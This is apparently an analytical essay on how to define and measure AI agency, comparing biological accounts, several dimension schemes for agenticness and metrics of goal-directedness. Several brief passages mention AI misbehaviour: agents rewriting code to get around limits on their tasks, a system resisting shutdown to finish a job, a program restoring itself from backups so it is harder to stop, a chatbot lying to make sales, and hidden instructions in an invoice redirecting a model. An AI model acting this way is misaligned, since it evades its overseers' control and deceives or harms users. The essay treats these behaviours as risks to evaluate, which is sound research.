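Several of these writers have applied the biological account to AI, and some conclude that no current AI system is an agent. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them a goal nobody assigned to them, to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when they are as broad as completing text in some language. A self-driving car may choose among tasks without help, but it does so on behalf of the people who built or use it. Jaeger would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

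In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism could attend to indefinitely many features of the world, and that which of them matter depends on what is good or bad for it. They argue that a program never has to work out what matters in this sense, because somebody has already defined its problem. They also hold that real motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. They therefore see a sharp break between living things and machines, where Levin sees a continuum.

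One objection is that people also get many goals from others. An employee who files expenses because a manager asked is still acting. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that a person takes on social norms and then succeeds or fails by them, with consequences for that person. That's fair, but it moves the dispute from where a goal came from to whether failure affects the system that pursues it.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions to language models in the most detail. It finds that ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people and machines outside it keep it running. It also isn't obvious what the system would be: the text it is processing, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which doesn't depend on any of this to exist. ChatGPT also fails the normativity condition, because its developers chose the function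 that training minimised and its mistakes have no consequences for it. As evidence, the paper says that a language model doesn't notice its errors unless somebody prompts it to look for them. Coding agents now run tests and fix what fails without a new prompt, which weakens that evidence. The underlying argument still applies, since a person or a company decided that the tests should pass.

The verdict on asymmetry is more mixed. A bare model only responds to prompts. But it feeds each word it produces back into its own input, and developers can add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models to interact with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the model more of a source of its own activity. They still deny that the result is a genuine agent, and prefer to call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

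They also concede that their conclusion depends on their theory of mind. Functionalists define mental properties by what a system's internal states do, whatever the system is made of. If agency means drawing suitable inferences from representations of the world, a model that reads a forecast and tells someone to take an umbrella can qualify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom they discuss, describes such systems as having "agency without intelligence".

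Leonard Dung gives each system an "agency profile" across several dimensions, such as goal-directedness and planning (summarised in Ranisch and Salloch, 2026, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*). None of the dimensions mentions metabolism or self-maintenance, so a program can score highly without either. A defender of the biological view could reply that Dung lists what agents do but leaves out what makes them agents. Dung's approach seems more useful than the biological view for comparing machines, but that doesn't refute the reply, because the profiles could help us compare machines even if they don't measure agency.

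### Where an AI scale should start

If all three biological conditions are necessary, every current AI system scores zero. A chatbot without tools would get the same score as a coding agent with access to a company's bank account, so nobody could use the scale to decide which needs more supervision. The mixed verdict on asymmetry suggests an alternative. Even if no AI system is an agent proper, some could be the source of their own activity to a greater degree than others, and a scale could grade that difference without using the word "agent".

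The lowest step in Levin's account is a simple feedback loop, so a thermostat gets a low score rather than zero. A scale based on Tomasello's stages would start with systems that can choose flexibly whether to act, so a thermostat would score zero.

The choice of zero doesn't change how systems rank, but it does change the ratios between their scores. Suppose a thermostat scores 1, a chatbot 2 and a coding agent 4. Moving the zero up by one step makes the scores 0, 1 and 3. The coding agent's score was twice the chatbot's and is now three times as high, so claims about ratios mean nothing on a scale whose zero can be moved.

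Whether feedback loops score 0 or 1 for agency also matters if an evaluator multiplies agency by potential harm. Suppose a simple controller that regulates pressure in a chemical reactor scores 5 for potential harm. The product is 5 if feedback loops score 1 for agency and 0 if they score 0, although the controller can release the same amount of gas in both cases. Evaluators should therefore never interpret a score of 0 for agency as an absence of risk.

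Most risk assessment, then, doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute, because the dangers that people associate with agents don't seem to require a system to have goals of its own. Ranisch and Salloch mention AI agents that rewrote code to get around limits on their tasks, and they point out that a similar shortcut in a hospital could endanger patients. The danger to the patient would be the same whether the goal came from the software or from its developer. Jaeger argues instead that because true artificial agency is so unlikely, discussion should concentrate on the dangers of current narrow AI, but this follows only if the dangers associated with agents do require such goals. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics tend to overlook real risks.

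Researchers can also measure behaviour without taking a side. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports rankings and patterns of imitation among language-model agents. It says that these agents have no body and no stake in the outcome, and it leaves open whether the differences between them are real in any deeper sense.

The dispute does matter for responsibility. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that calling autonomous weapons agents hides the people who authorised them and who should answer for what the weapons do. A profile could make this worse if officials treated a high score as an excuse. Recording both how much autonomy the system has and who granted it would help.

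If the biological account is right, an AI system has no built-in drive to survive, but an evaluator might still see it resist being switched off. A system told to finish a week-long job can't finish it if someone switches it off partway through, so it could resist for the sake of the job without caring about its own existence.

Self-maintenance may be worth recording whether or not it makes a system more agentic. A program that earned money, rented its own servers and restored itself from backups would still not have a metabolism, but it would depend less on the people who run it and be harder for them to stop.

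## Choosing the dimensions

People choose dimensions to answer a particular question, and that question largely determines which dimensions they leave out. Of the seven main sets of dimensions that have appeared since 2020, two are for anticipating danger, two are for deciding how much oversight a system needs, and three are mainly for describing and comparing agents.

### Anticipating danger

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six dimensions in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), which examines the argument that very capable AI systems could take control from people. In Ngo's account, a highly agentic system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world (self-awareness). It considers many courses of action, including long ones (planning), and picks one by the value of its outcome (consequentialism). It considers effects far away or far in the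 future (scale). It works as a unit towards the plan it judges best (coherence) and revises the plan when circumstances change (flexibility).

Ngo treated each trait as a matter of degree and presented the list as a starting point. A system could be strong on some traits and weak on others. For example, a model that learned only from third-person descriptions of the world might understand physics very well without representing itself at all.

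All six traits concern how a system makes decisions, which suits a question about what a future AI might try to do. They leave out deployment, so a program on an isolated computer could get the top score on all six, and connecting it to a bank's payment system wouldn't change its scores.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was written to anticipate harms from systems that companies and researchers were already trying to build, and to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. It identifies four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts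 as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

To do a literature review with a search engine, someone has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and compile the notes. WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, could do some of this given only the topic. It is more agentic than the search engine at this task, partly because nobody tells it which papers matter.

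The four characteristics also fit principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. For example, a homeowner who hires an estate agent lets the agent act on their behalf without spelling out every step, and can't assume that the agent's incentives match their own.

The definition of long-term planning seems too broad. A climate model that predicts temperatures in 2100 satisfies the part about predictions but doesn't plan anything. Chan and colleagues also say that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product. Yet a welding robot acts on metal with nobody in between, so it should score highly on directness of impact. A better explanation of its low agency is that an engineer specified every movement in advance. The dimensions also don't measure how much is at stake, so a program that changes a playlist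 can score as highly on directness of impact as one that changes a patient's medication.

### Deciding how much oversight a system needs

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, considers who should prevent an agent's mistakes. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the assistant buy anything, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent.

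"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" divides agenticness into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Environmental complexity includes how many fields, people and tools the work involves and how long it takes. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Independent execution is how reliably it reaches its goals with little human intervention or supervision.

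Shavit and colleagues break agenticness into four components that don't separate it from performance or generality, though they call it conceptually distinct from both. Goal complexity explicitly counts the range of goals, and all four components depend on what the system can achieve. None of the components covers the consequences of failure or a system's physical effects, though the researchers accept that physical effects, such as those of a driverless car, can increase the risks of an agentic system.

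Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 preprint grades AI systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They derived these from the definitions of an agent they had collected, though they concede that not every definition mentions generality. Each dimension has six levels. The table shows the levels for three of the dimensions and where they placed their four example systems. "Claude" in the table refers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

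| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Pursues no goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task: AlphaGo |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; a person stays ready to take over: ChatGPT-3.5 | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions: AlphaGo | Masters a family of related tasks: Waymo |
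| 3 | Does most tasks alone; a person provides input on critical decisions: AlphaGo, Claude | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly: ChatGPT-3.5 | Works in several different domains: ChatGPT-3.5, Claude |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances: Waymo | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard: Claude, Waymo | Works in most domains of human thought |
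| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

On the fourth dimension, efficacy, the scores run from 1 for AlphaGo to 4 for Waymo.

The autonomy levels adapt the SAE's levels of driving automation. AlphaGo gets a 3 because it chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 because people have to start each task and check the output. Claude gets a 3 for carrying out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. Waymo gets a 4 even though people monitor its cars remotely and a car may ask for help in unusual situations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't treat a higher score as better. They argue against full autonomy unless a system is robustly aligned, has limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained environment.

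Goal complexity depends on factors such as the number of steps, the choices at each step, the constraints, and whether the system has to balance competing aims. A search drone, for example, has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Waymo's score of 4 reflects the need to balance safety, speed and comfort.

ChatGPT-3.5's score of 3 is harder to justify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it that score because the model responds sensibly to many complicated requests, but they say it lacks the reasoning to break up sufficiently complex ones. Level 3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, so a second rater could reasonably give it a 2. Level 5 also combines abilities that don't have to go together. A chatbot that responds to "make this sound nicer" is interpreting an underspecified request, but it isn't creating its own goals.

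Each dimension is supposed to inform a different decision about oversight. Evaluators can check a system with a simple goal, such as summarising documents, by comparing its summaries with human ones. Checking is harder when a system balances several long-term aims, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that evaluators may then need tools for inspecting the model's internal reasoning. A system's generality helps determine whether rules should cover one sector or many.

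Their set has no separate dimension for memory or planning. They suggest using plan length to approximate goal complexity, but a driverless car balances many aims over a few seconds, while a backup program may follow one simple aim for years. The number of aims and how long a system pursues them both matter to somebody supervising it, and a single score for goal complexity can hide either one.

*Nature* published the preprint *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* on 12 August 2026 under a new title, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The new abstract, which the website The Living Library reproduces, keeps the four dimensions and the plan to grade each one. The main change is that the preprint's abstract offered an opportunity to develop approaches that better reflect society's goals, whereas the *Nature* abstract offers "guidance for effective AI governance".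 Neither abstract mentions testing whether raters agree on the profiles or whether the profiles predict harm.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a smaller set for regulators, consisting of preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence.

### Describing and comparing agents

The philosopher Leonard Dung's agency profile, from *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy here means the ability to affect the world directly, and intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung wanted to determine which AI systems are agents, and thought this might help answer whether agency can give a machine moral status and when an AI might seek power. His dimensions are similar to those of Chan and colleagues, but he adds autonomy and intentionality and leaves out underspecification.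 His profile also doesn't include the difficulty or variety of a system's tasks.

Bent wanted researchers to have a vocabulary for describing and comparing very different systems. Bent rates systems that meet the minimum requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means using memory to operate consistently over time. Recovering from errors is part of autonomy rather than adaptation, which means doing better on later attempts.

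Bent places a robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals. It reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy because it can return to its charger when the battery is low. A personal assistant that books travel and makes calls is at the threshold level for learning and at the intermediate level for everything else. The two therefore get the same level for autonomy and differ by only one level on environmental interaction and goals, even though the assistant can spend its owner's savings and the vacuum cleaner can do little more than minor household damage. Bent's levels measure how sophisticated a system's interaction with its environment is, but not how much damage it could do.

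Lassiter and Bent later matched the same five dimensions to existing metrics and benchmarks. For environmental interaction, one metric scores how efficiently an agent finds its way to a target:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of attempts, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. Suppose a robot reaches a sofa 10 metres away by walking 20 metres, then fails to find a bed. It scores 0.5 for the sofa and 0 for the bed, so its average is 0.25.

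Another metric, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one. It then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent with ten opportunities that chooses well six times, misuses a tool once and ignores a better one three times scores (6 − 1 − 1.5) / 10, or 0.35.

These metrics are well defined, but they mostly measure skill. A robot that takes a shorter route to the sofa is better at finding sofas, but it's not clear that this makes it more agentic.

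Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, was interested in whether a system does anything when nobody has asked it to. The scale has seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | Thinking without a prompt |
| Temporal persistence | Keeping memory and identity between sessions |
| Environmental agency | Noticing its surroundings, adapting and using tools |
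| Social agency | Contacting people, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries |
| Creative agency | Making and publishing its own work |
| Self-awareness | Modelling its own abilities and states, and defending its identity |
| Goal formation | Breaking down tasks, planning and setting its own objectives |

Each dimension runs from 0 (dormant) to 5 (sovereign), and each system gets one score for when it is in use and another for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must still do something that comes from its internal state after the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event. Otherwise it gets at most a 3, and a report that runs every night gets a 2.

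Presgraves scored six systems. Claude Code averaged 2.29 in use and 0.57 while idle, and everything it did while idle came from schedules that users had set. Only Airi, a companion program, passed the test, averaging 3.71 in use and 3.86 while idle.

Presgraves discloses that he developed Airi and was the only rater. The result also depends on how a rater interprets Airi's internal timer. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time, and that Airi's internal state determines what it does with that time. He accepts that a rater who saw the timer as a schedule would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 were capped, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14.

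The scale leaves out the consequences of a system's actions almost entirely, so an AI companion that publishes poems without being prompted ranks above a coding agent that can change a company's software.

### Matching the sets

The table lines up the seven sets. Brackets mean that a property is only part of the dimension named.

| Property | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Bent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Presgraves |
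|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | Consequentialism, coherence | Goal-directedness | – | Goal-directedness | Goal-directed behaviour | – | – |
| Difficulty of the goal | – | – | Goal complexity | – | (Goal-directed behaviour) | Goal complexity | – |
| Looking ahead | Planning, scale | Long-term planning | (Environmental complexity) | Planning | (Goal-directed behaviour) | (Goal complexity) | (Goal formation) |
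| Working without people | – | (Directness of impact) | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Cognitive autonomy |
| Affecting the world directly | – | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy | (Environmental interaction) | Efficacy | (Environmental agency) |
| Working out the goal or method | – | Underspecification | – | – | – | (Goal complexity) | Goal formation |
| Coping with change | Flexibility | – | Adaptability | – | Learning and adaptation | – | (Environmental agency) |
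| Range of tasks | – | – | (Goal and environmental complexity) | – | – | Generality | – |
| Memory over time | – | – | – | – | Temporal coherence | – | Temporal persistence |
| Representing itself | Self-awareness | – | – | – | – | – | Self-awareness |
| Acting for reasons | – | – | – | Intentionality | – | – | – |

Presgraves's social and creative agency have no counterpart in the other sets. The other rows match only approximately, because several writers use the same word for different things.

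| Word | Whose set | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Acting without outside direction or control |
| Autonomy | Bent | Working without constant guidance, including recovering from errors |
| Efficacy | Dung | Affecting the world directly |
| Efficacy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Changing an environment, weighted by how consequential it is |
| Goal complexity | Shavit and colleagues | How hard a goal is for a person, and how many kinds of goal the system can achieve |
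| Goal complexity | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many steps, subgoals and competing aims a goal involves |
| Self-awareness | Ngo | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it |
| Self-awareness | Presgraves | Modelling its own abilities and states, and defending its identity |

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in another way. In a passage that Chan and colleagues quote, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A factory robot that repeats the same weld all year has little autonomy in this sense, even though it is highly autonomous in the sense of working without help.

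Dimensions with different names can also overlap. Shavit and colleagues illustrate environmental complexity by comparing a program that plays every board game with one that plays only chess, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use board games to illustrate level 2 of generality. An evaluator who combined the two sets of dimensions would count the same difference twice.

Bent matches independent execution to directness of impact, but a system can have one without the other. A program that monitors the weather for a year and sends its forecasts to a meteorologist works independently without changing anything directly. A loan program that a clerk starts for each application does little independently, but its impact is direct if its refusals take effect at once.

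### Four tests for a dimension

Before adding a dimension to a profile, a designer can check that evaluators can observe it, that it measures something other than capability, that it is relevant to the decision, and that raters agree when scoring it.

A dimension is observable if an evaluator can say what evidence would change the score. Presgraves's idle test is easy to observe, since the evaluator can switch off the schedules and read the logs. Ngo's coherence dimension is harder, because an outsider often can't tell whether a system abandoned a plan due to an internal conflict or new information.

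To check that a dimension isn't just capability under another name, a designer can imagine two systems that can do the same tasks equally well and ask whether their scores could differ. Directness of impact passes because one system might need approval for every action. Goal-directedness also passes because one might abandon tasks it could have finished. Goal complexity, as Shavit and colleagues define it, fails because it measures what a system can achieve. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* likewise separates an agent's capability from its permissions and its behaviour. A property that fails this test is still worth recording under capability.

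To apply the decision test, a designer asks what someone would do differently if the score rose by one level. A hospital deciding whether an agent may send prescriptions to a pharmacy would care about directness of impact but probably not about creative agency. A regulator looking at companion apps for children might care a lot about social agency. Whether a dimension passes the test can therefore depend on the profile.

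Raters also need to give similar scores when they see the same evidence. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as seriously as one between 0 and 5, which is too strict for a scale with ordered levels. A weighted version takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between raters / average squared gap expected by chance)

If the average squared gap is 0.5 and chance would produce 2.5, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. Squaring the gaps treats the levels as evenly spaced, so an evaluator should also report how often raters differ by one level, two levels and so on. Few of the sets have been tested for agreement between raters. Presgraves says this agreement is unknown for his scale, and Bent describes the example profiles as purely illustrative.

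### Generality

Generality does well on the decision test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialised system may do serious damage in one field but is unlikely to affect many at once. A general system can carry risks from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly in a setting its designers never considered.

Generality does less well on observability and agreement. Evaluators can test a system on many tasks, but its generality rating depends on how well it has to perform on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on work on general AI by Morris and colleagues, who define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Suppose a model matches the median skilled adult in 12 of 20 domains but reaches the 90th percentile in only 5. It would be at level 4 of generality by the lower standard, because it works in most domains, but at level 3 by the higher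 one.

Raters might also disagree about what counts as a domain. Waymo gets a 2 because driving is a single family of related tasks. But driving includes reading signs, predicting what pedestrians will do and planning a route. A rater who saw these as different cognitive abilities could give it a 3.

Generality fails the capability test, since two systems that do the same tasks equally well are equally general by definition. It can also raise the profile of a system that does little by itself. ChatGPT-3.5 scores two levels higher than AlphaGo on generality, although it is less autonomous. The score can still be right, but generality is an odd measure of how agentic a system is.

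One solution is to score the range of tasks that a deployment allows. A language model deployed only to file invoices would then get a 1, while the same model deployed as an open-ended assistant would get a 3. This version passes the capability test and still lets a regulator see which sectors a system operates in. However, the limits on a deployment may fail. A fraudster might hide instructions in an invoice that get the model to do something else, and the damage would then depend partly on what the model can do. An evaluator should therefore also record the breadth of the model's capabilities, separately from its agenticness.

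### Intentionality

Intentionality has a different problem, because its meaning depends on a theory of mind. On the standard philosophical account, people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires cause their action in the right way. For example, someone opens a window because they want fresh air and believe that opening it will let some in. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that shows why the words "in the right way" are necessary. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally.

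Kasirzadeh and Gabriel group Dung with philosophers who think agency requires intentions based on mental states such as beliefs and desires. Their own account doesn't require human-like mental states, since a robot can cross a room and pursue complex goals in it without having beliefs like a person's. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* also lists intentionality among its dimensions, but defines it as representing states of the world as goals and pursuing them, which is very close to goal-directedness.

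An evaluator could try to observe intentionality in two ways. Daniel Dennett proposed the first, which is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and see whether this reliably predicts its behaviour. Intentionality measured this way nearly duplicates goal-directedness as Chan and colleagues define it, since they also ask whether a system acts as if it has an objective. The second is to look inside the system for states that represent the world and the system's goals, and to show that these states cause its behaviour. This would measure something different from goal-directedness, but raters would first have to agree on which internal patterns count as a belief or a desire, and philosophers still disagree about that for people.

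At least on this stricter reading, intentionality is distinct from capability, because two chatbots could give equally good advice even if only one acted for reasons. Whether intentionality matters to a decision depends on who is deciding. It may be essential for someone asking whether a machine has moral status, which was one of Dung's questions.

A shop can also investigate whether its chatbot is lying without settling whether the chatbot has beliefs. Suppose the chatbot tells customers that a jacket is in stock when it isn't. If it has the wrong stock list, the shop should correct the list. If it makes false claims in order to sell things, the developer needs to change how it behaves. To tell these cases apart, the shop can give the chatbot an accurate stock list and compare conversations in which a false claim would help make a sale with conversations in which it wouldn't. If false claims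 rise from 2% to 30% when a sale depends on them, the shop has good evidence that they serve a goal.

A profile for assessing risk can therefore leave out intentionality for now and measure goal-directedness instead, provided evaluators can distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that only appears to.

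## Measuring goal-directedness

A measure of goal-directedness can test whether pursuing a goal explains what a system does, or how much of its ability the system uses to pursue that goal. The two results can differ. Suppose a child who has just learned chess plays a grandmaster who is reading a newspaper during the game. Both are trying to win, and that goal explains both players' moves. The child plays as well as they can and loses, while the grandmaster wins using only a fraction of their skill.

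Comparing how often the two players win would hide this. Lassiter and Bent's definition of goal-directed behaviour, the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, would hide it too. By that definition, the grandmaster is more goal-directed no matter how little attention they pay.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's test for treating a system as a rational agent into a calculation by adding a rival explanation, that the system is a device. Describing a system as a device means giving a rule that maps each input to an output, while describing it as an agent means giving a goal and assuming that the system usually takes the best action for that goal.

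A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with a goal. Newton's laws directly predict its curved path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a network that can play Go well without looking ahead. A description of this network as a device is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So a system that only reacts can still be easier to explain by a goal.

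Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two explanations and update them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

On the right, the agent probability is an average over every combination of a listed goal and a possible error rate for the system, and the device probability is an average over many possible rules.

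They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that chooses its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, or as an agent whose goal is to reach one of the balloons. The odds in the table are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
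|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely have led there.

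The random case shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. The device explanation wins, but both explanations predict the 100 moves worse than guessing each of the four directions with equal probability. An evaluator should therefore report both the odds and how well the winning explanation predicts the behaviour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as its baseline rather than a set of devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the hypothesis "this system is pursuing goal U" predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

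The hypothesis has to allow for imperfect systems, since a clumsy mouse can still want cheese. For every level of success that a system could have at U, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its success rate. For a single decision, the result is a formula with one adjustable number, β:

probability of an option = exp(β × its expected utility) / sum of the same quantity over all options

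When β is 0, the formula predicts random choices, and as β grows it predicts the best option more and more often. The evaluator picks the β that best fits the system and calculates the score:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, π* is one of the imperfect pursuers of U, D is a decision, and n_D is the number of options at that decision. Each π* can use what the system observes before it decides. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

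Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the one its supposed goal favours 90% of the time. If that option is worth 1 and the other 0, the best β is about 2.2, which makes the formula predict the favoured option 90% of the time. Guessing would give each option 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the score for each decision is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

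The maximum is 1 bit, for a system that always picks the favoured option.

| Picks the favoured option | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The score rises slowly at first and then quickly as accuracy improves, so a system that is right 80% of the time gets just over a quarter of the maximum.

Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, because the best β becomes ten times smaller. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. A system that can't affect U at all always scores 0. A system that picks the favoured option only 10% of the time also scores 0.53, since consistently avoiding an option is as predictable as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an evaluator can put a minus sign on the scores of such systems.

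MEG also adds up over decisions. A system that makes one perfect choice between two options scores 1 bit, while a system that makes 100 such choices and gets 60 right scores about 2.9 bits. The second score is higher because there is more evidence that the goal has some influence, though a weak one. An evaluator comparing systems on tasks of different lengths should therefore divide each score by its maximum, which gives 1 and 0.03 here.

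MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid world where a program has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The more often they replaced the program's best action with a random one, the lower it scored. When they made the goal easier by widening it, the score for a program that plays perfectly fell from 37.8 with a goal one square wide to 16.8 at three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it, because a system could also reach it by behaving in many other ways.

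### When nobody knows the goal

An evaluator often doesn't know what goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. In such cases they search through a whole class of goals and report the highest score:

MEG = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)

In practice, a neural network represents the goal, and an algorithm adjusts both the network and β until the predictions stop improving.

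Adding candidate goals to a search can raise the highest score but never lower it. Suppose a program flips a coin at each of ten turns to choose left or right. If an evaluator tests a goal chosen in advance, such as ending up as far left as possible, the program will usually score close to 0. But there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten turns. If each leads to a different place, a search over all 1,024 destinations will always find one that fits all ten turns, and the program will score the maximum of 10 bits for a goal it doesn't have.

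One remedy is to subtract the information needed to pick the goal from the score. Picking one goal out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which cancels the score exactly. Orseau and colleagues do something similar when they divide the initial probability among the four balloons. Another remedy is to find the goal in one set of observations and score it on a new set, where the coin-flipping program would score about 0.

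MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude goals about the system's own actions and consider only goals about the results. Otherwise, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score for "doing exactly what it does". This limits how researchers can apply MEG to a chatbot, since the text a chatbot writes is its action. They would have to score it on an effect of the text, such as whether the user buys something.

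A search can also miss goals. In the grid world with the one-square goal, the search scored 34.3 on average, although the program's real goal scores 37.8. The algorithm can stop at a fairly good goal, so its result is only a lower bound. With wider goals, the search scored between 32 and 35, while the real goal scored about half as much. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its route better than "reach any of them". An evaluator who saw only the search result would conclude that the program had a narrower goal than its designers gave it.

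### Does the system use the ability it has?

A low MEG can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

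A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the model's abilities.

The example with two options shows how GD differs from MEG. Suppose two systems both pick the better option 90% of the time, so both have a MEG of 0.53 bits. Separate tests show that one could pick the better option every time, while the other can't do better than 90%. The more capable system has a GD of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The less capable one has a GD of (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.

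Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks with three to five virtual blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
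| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers | Those three, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without being given the heights | All five |

To make building harder, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to 20% of its updates.

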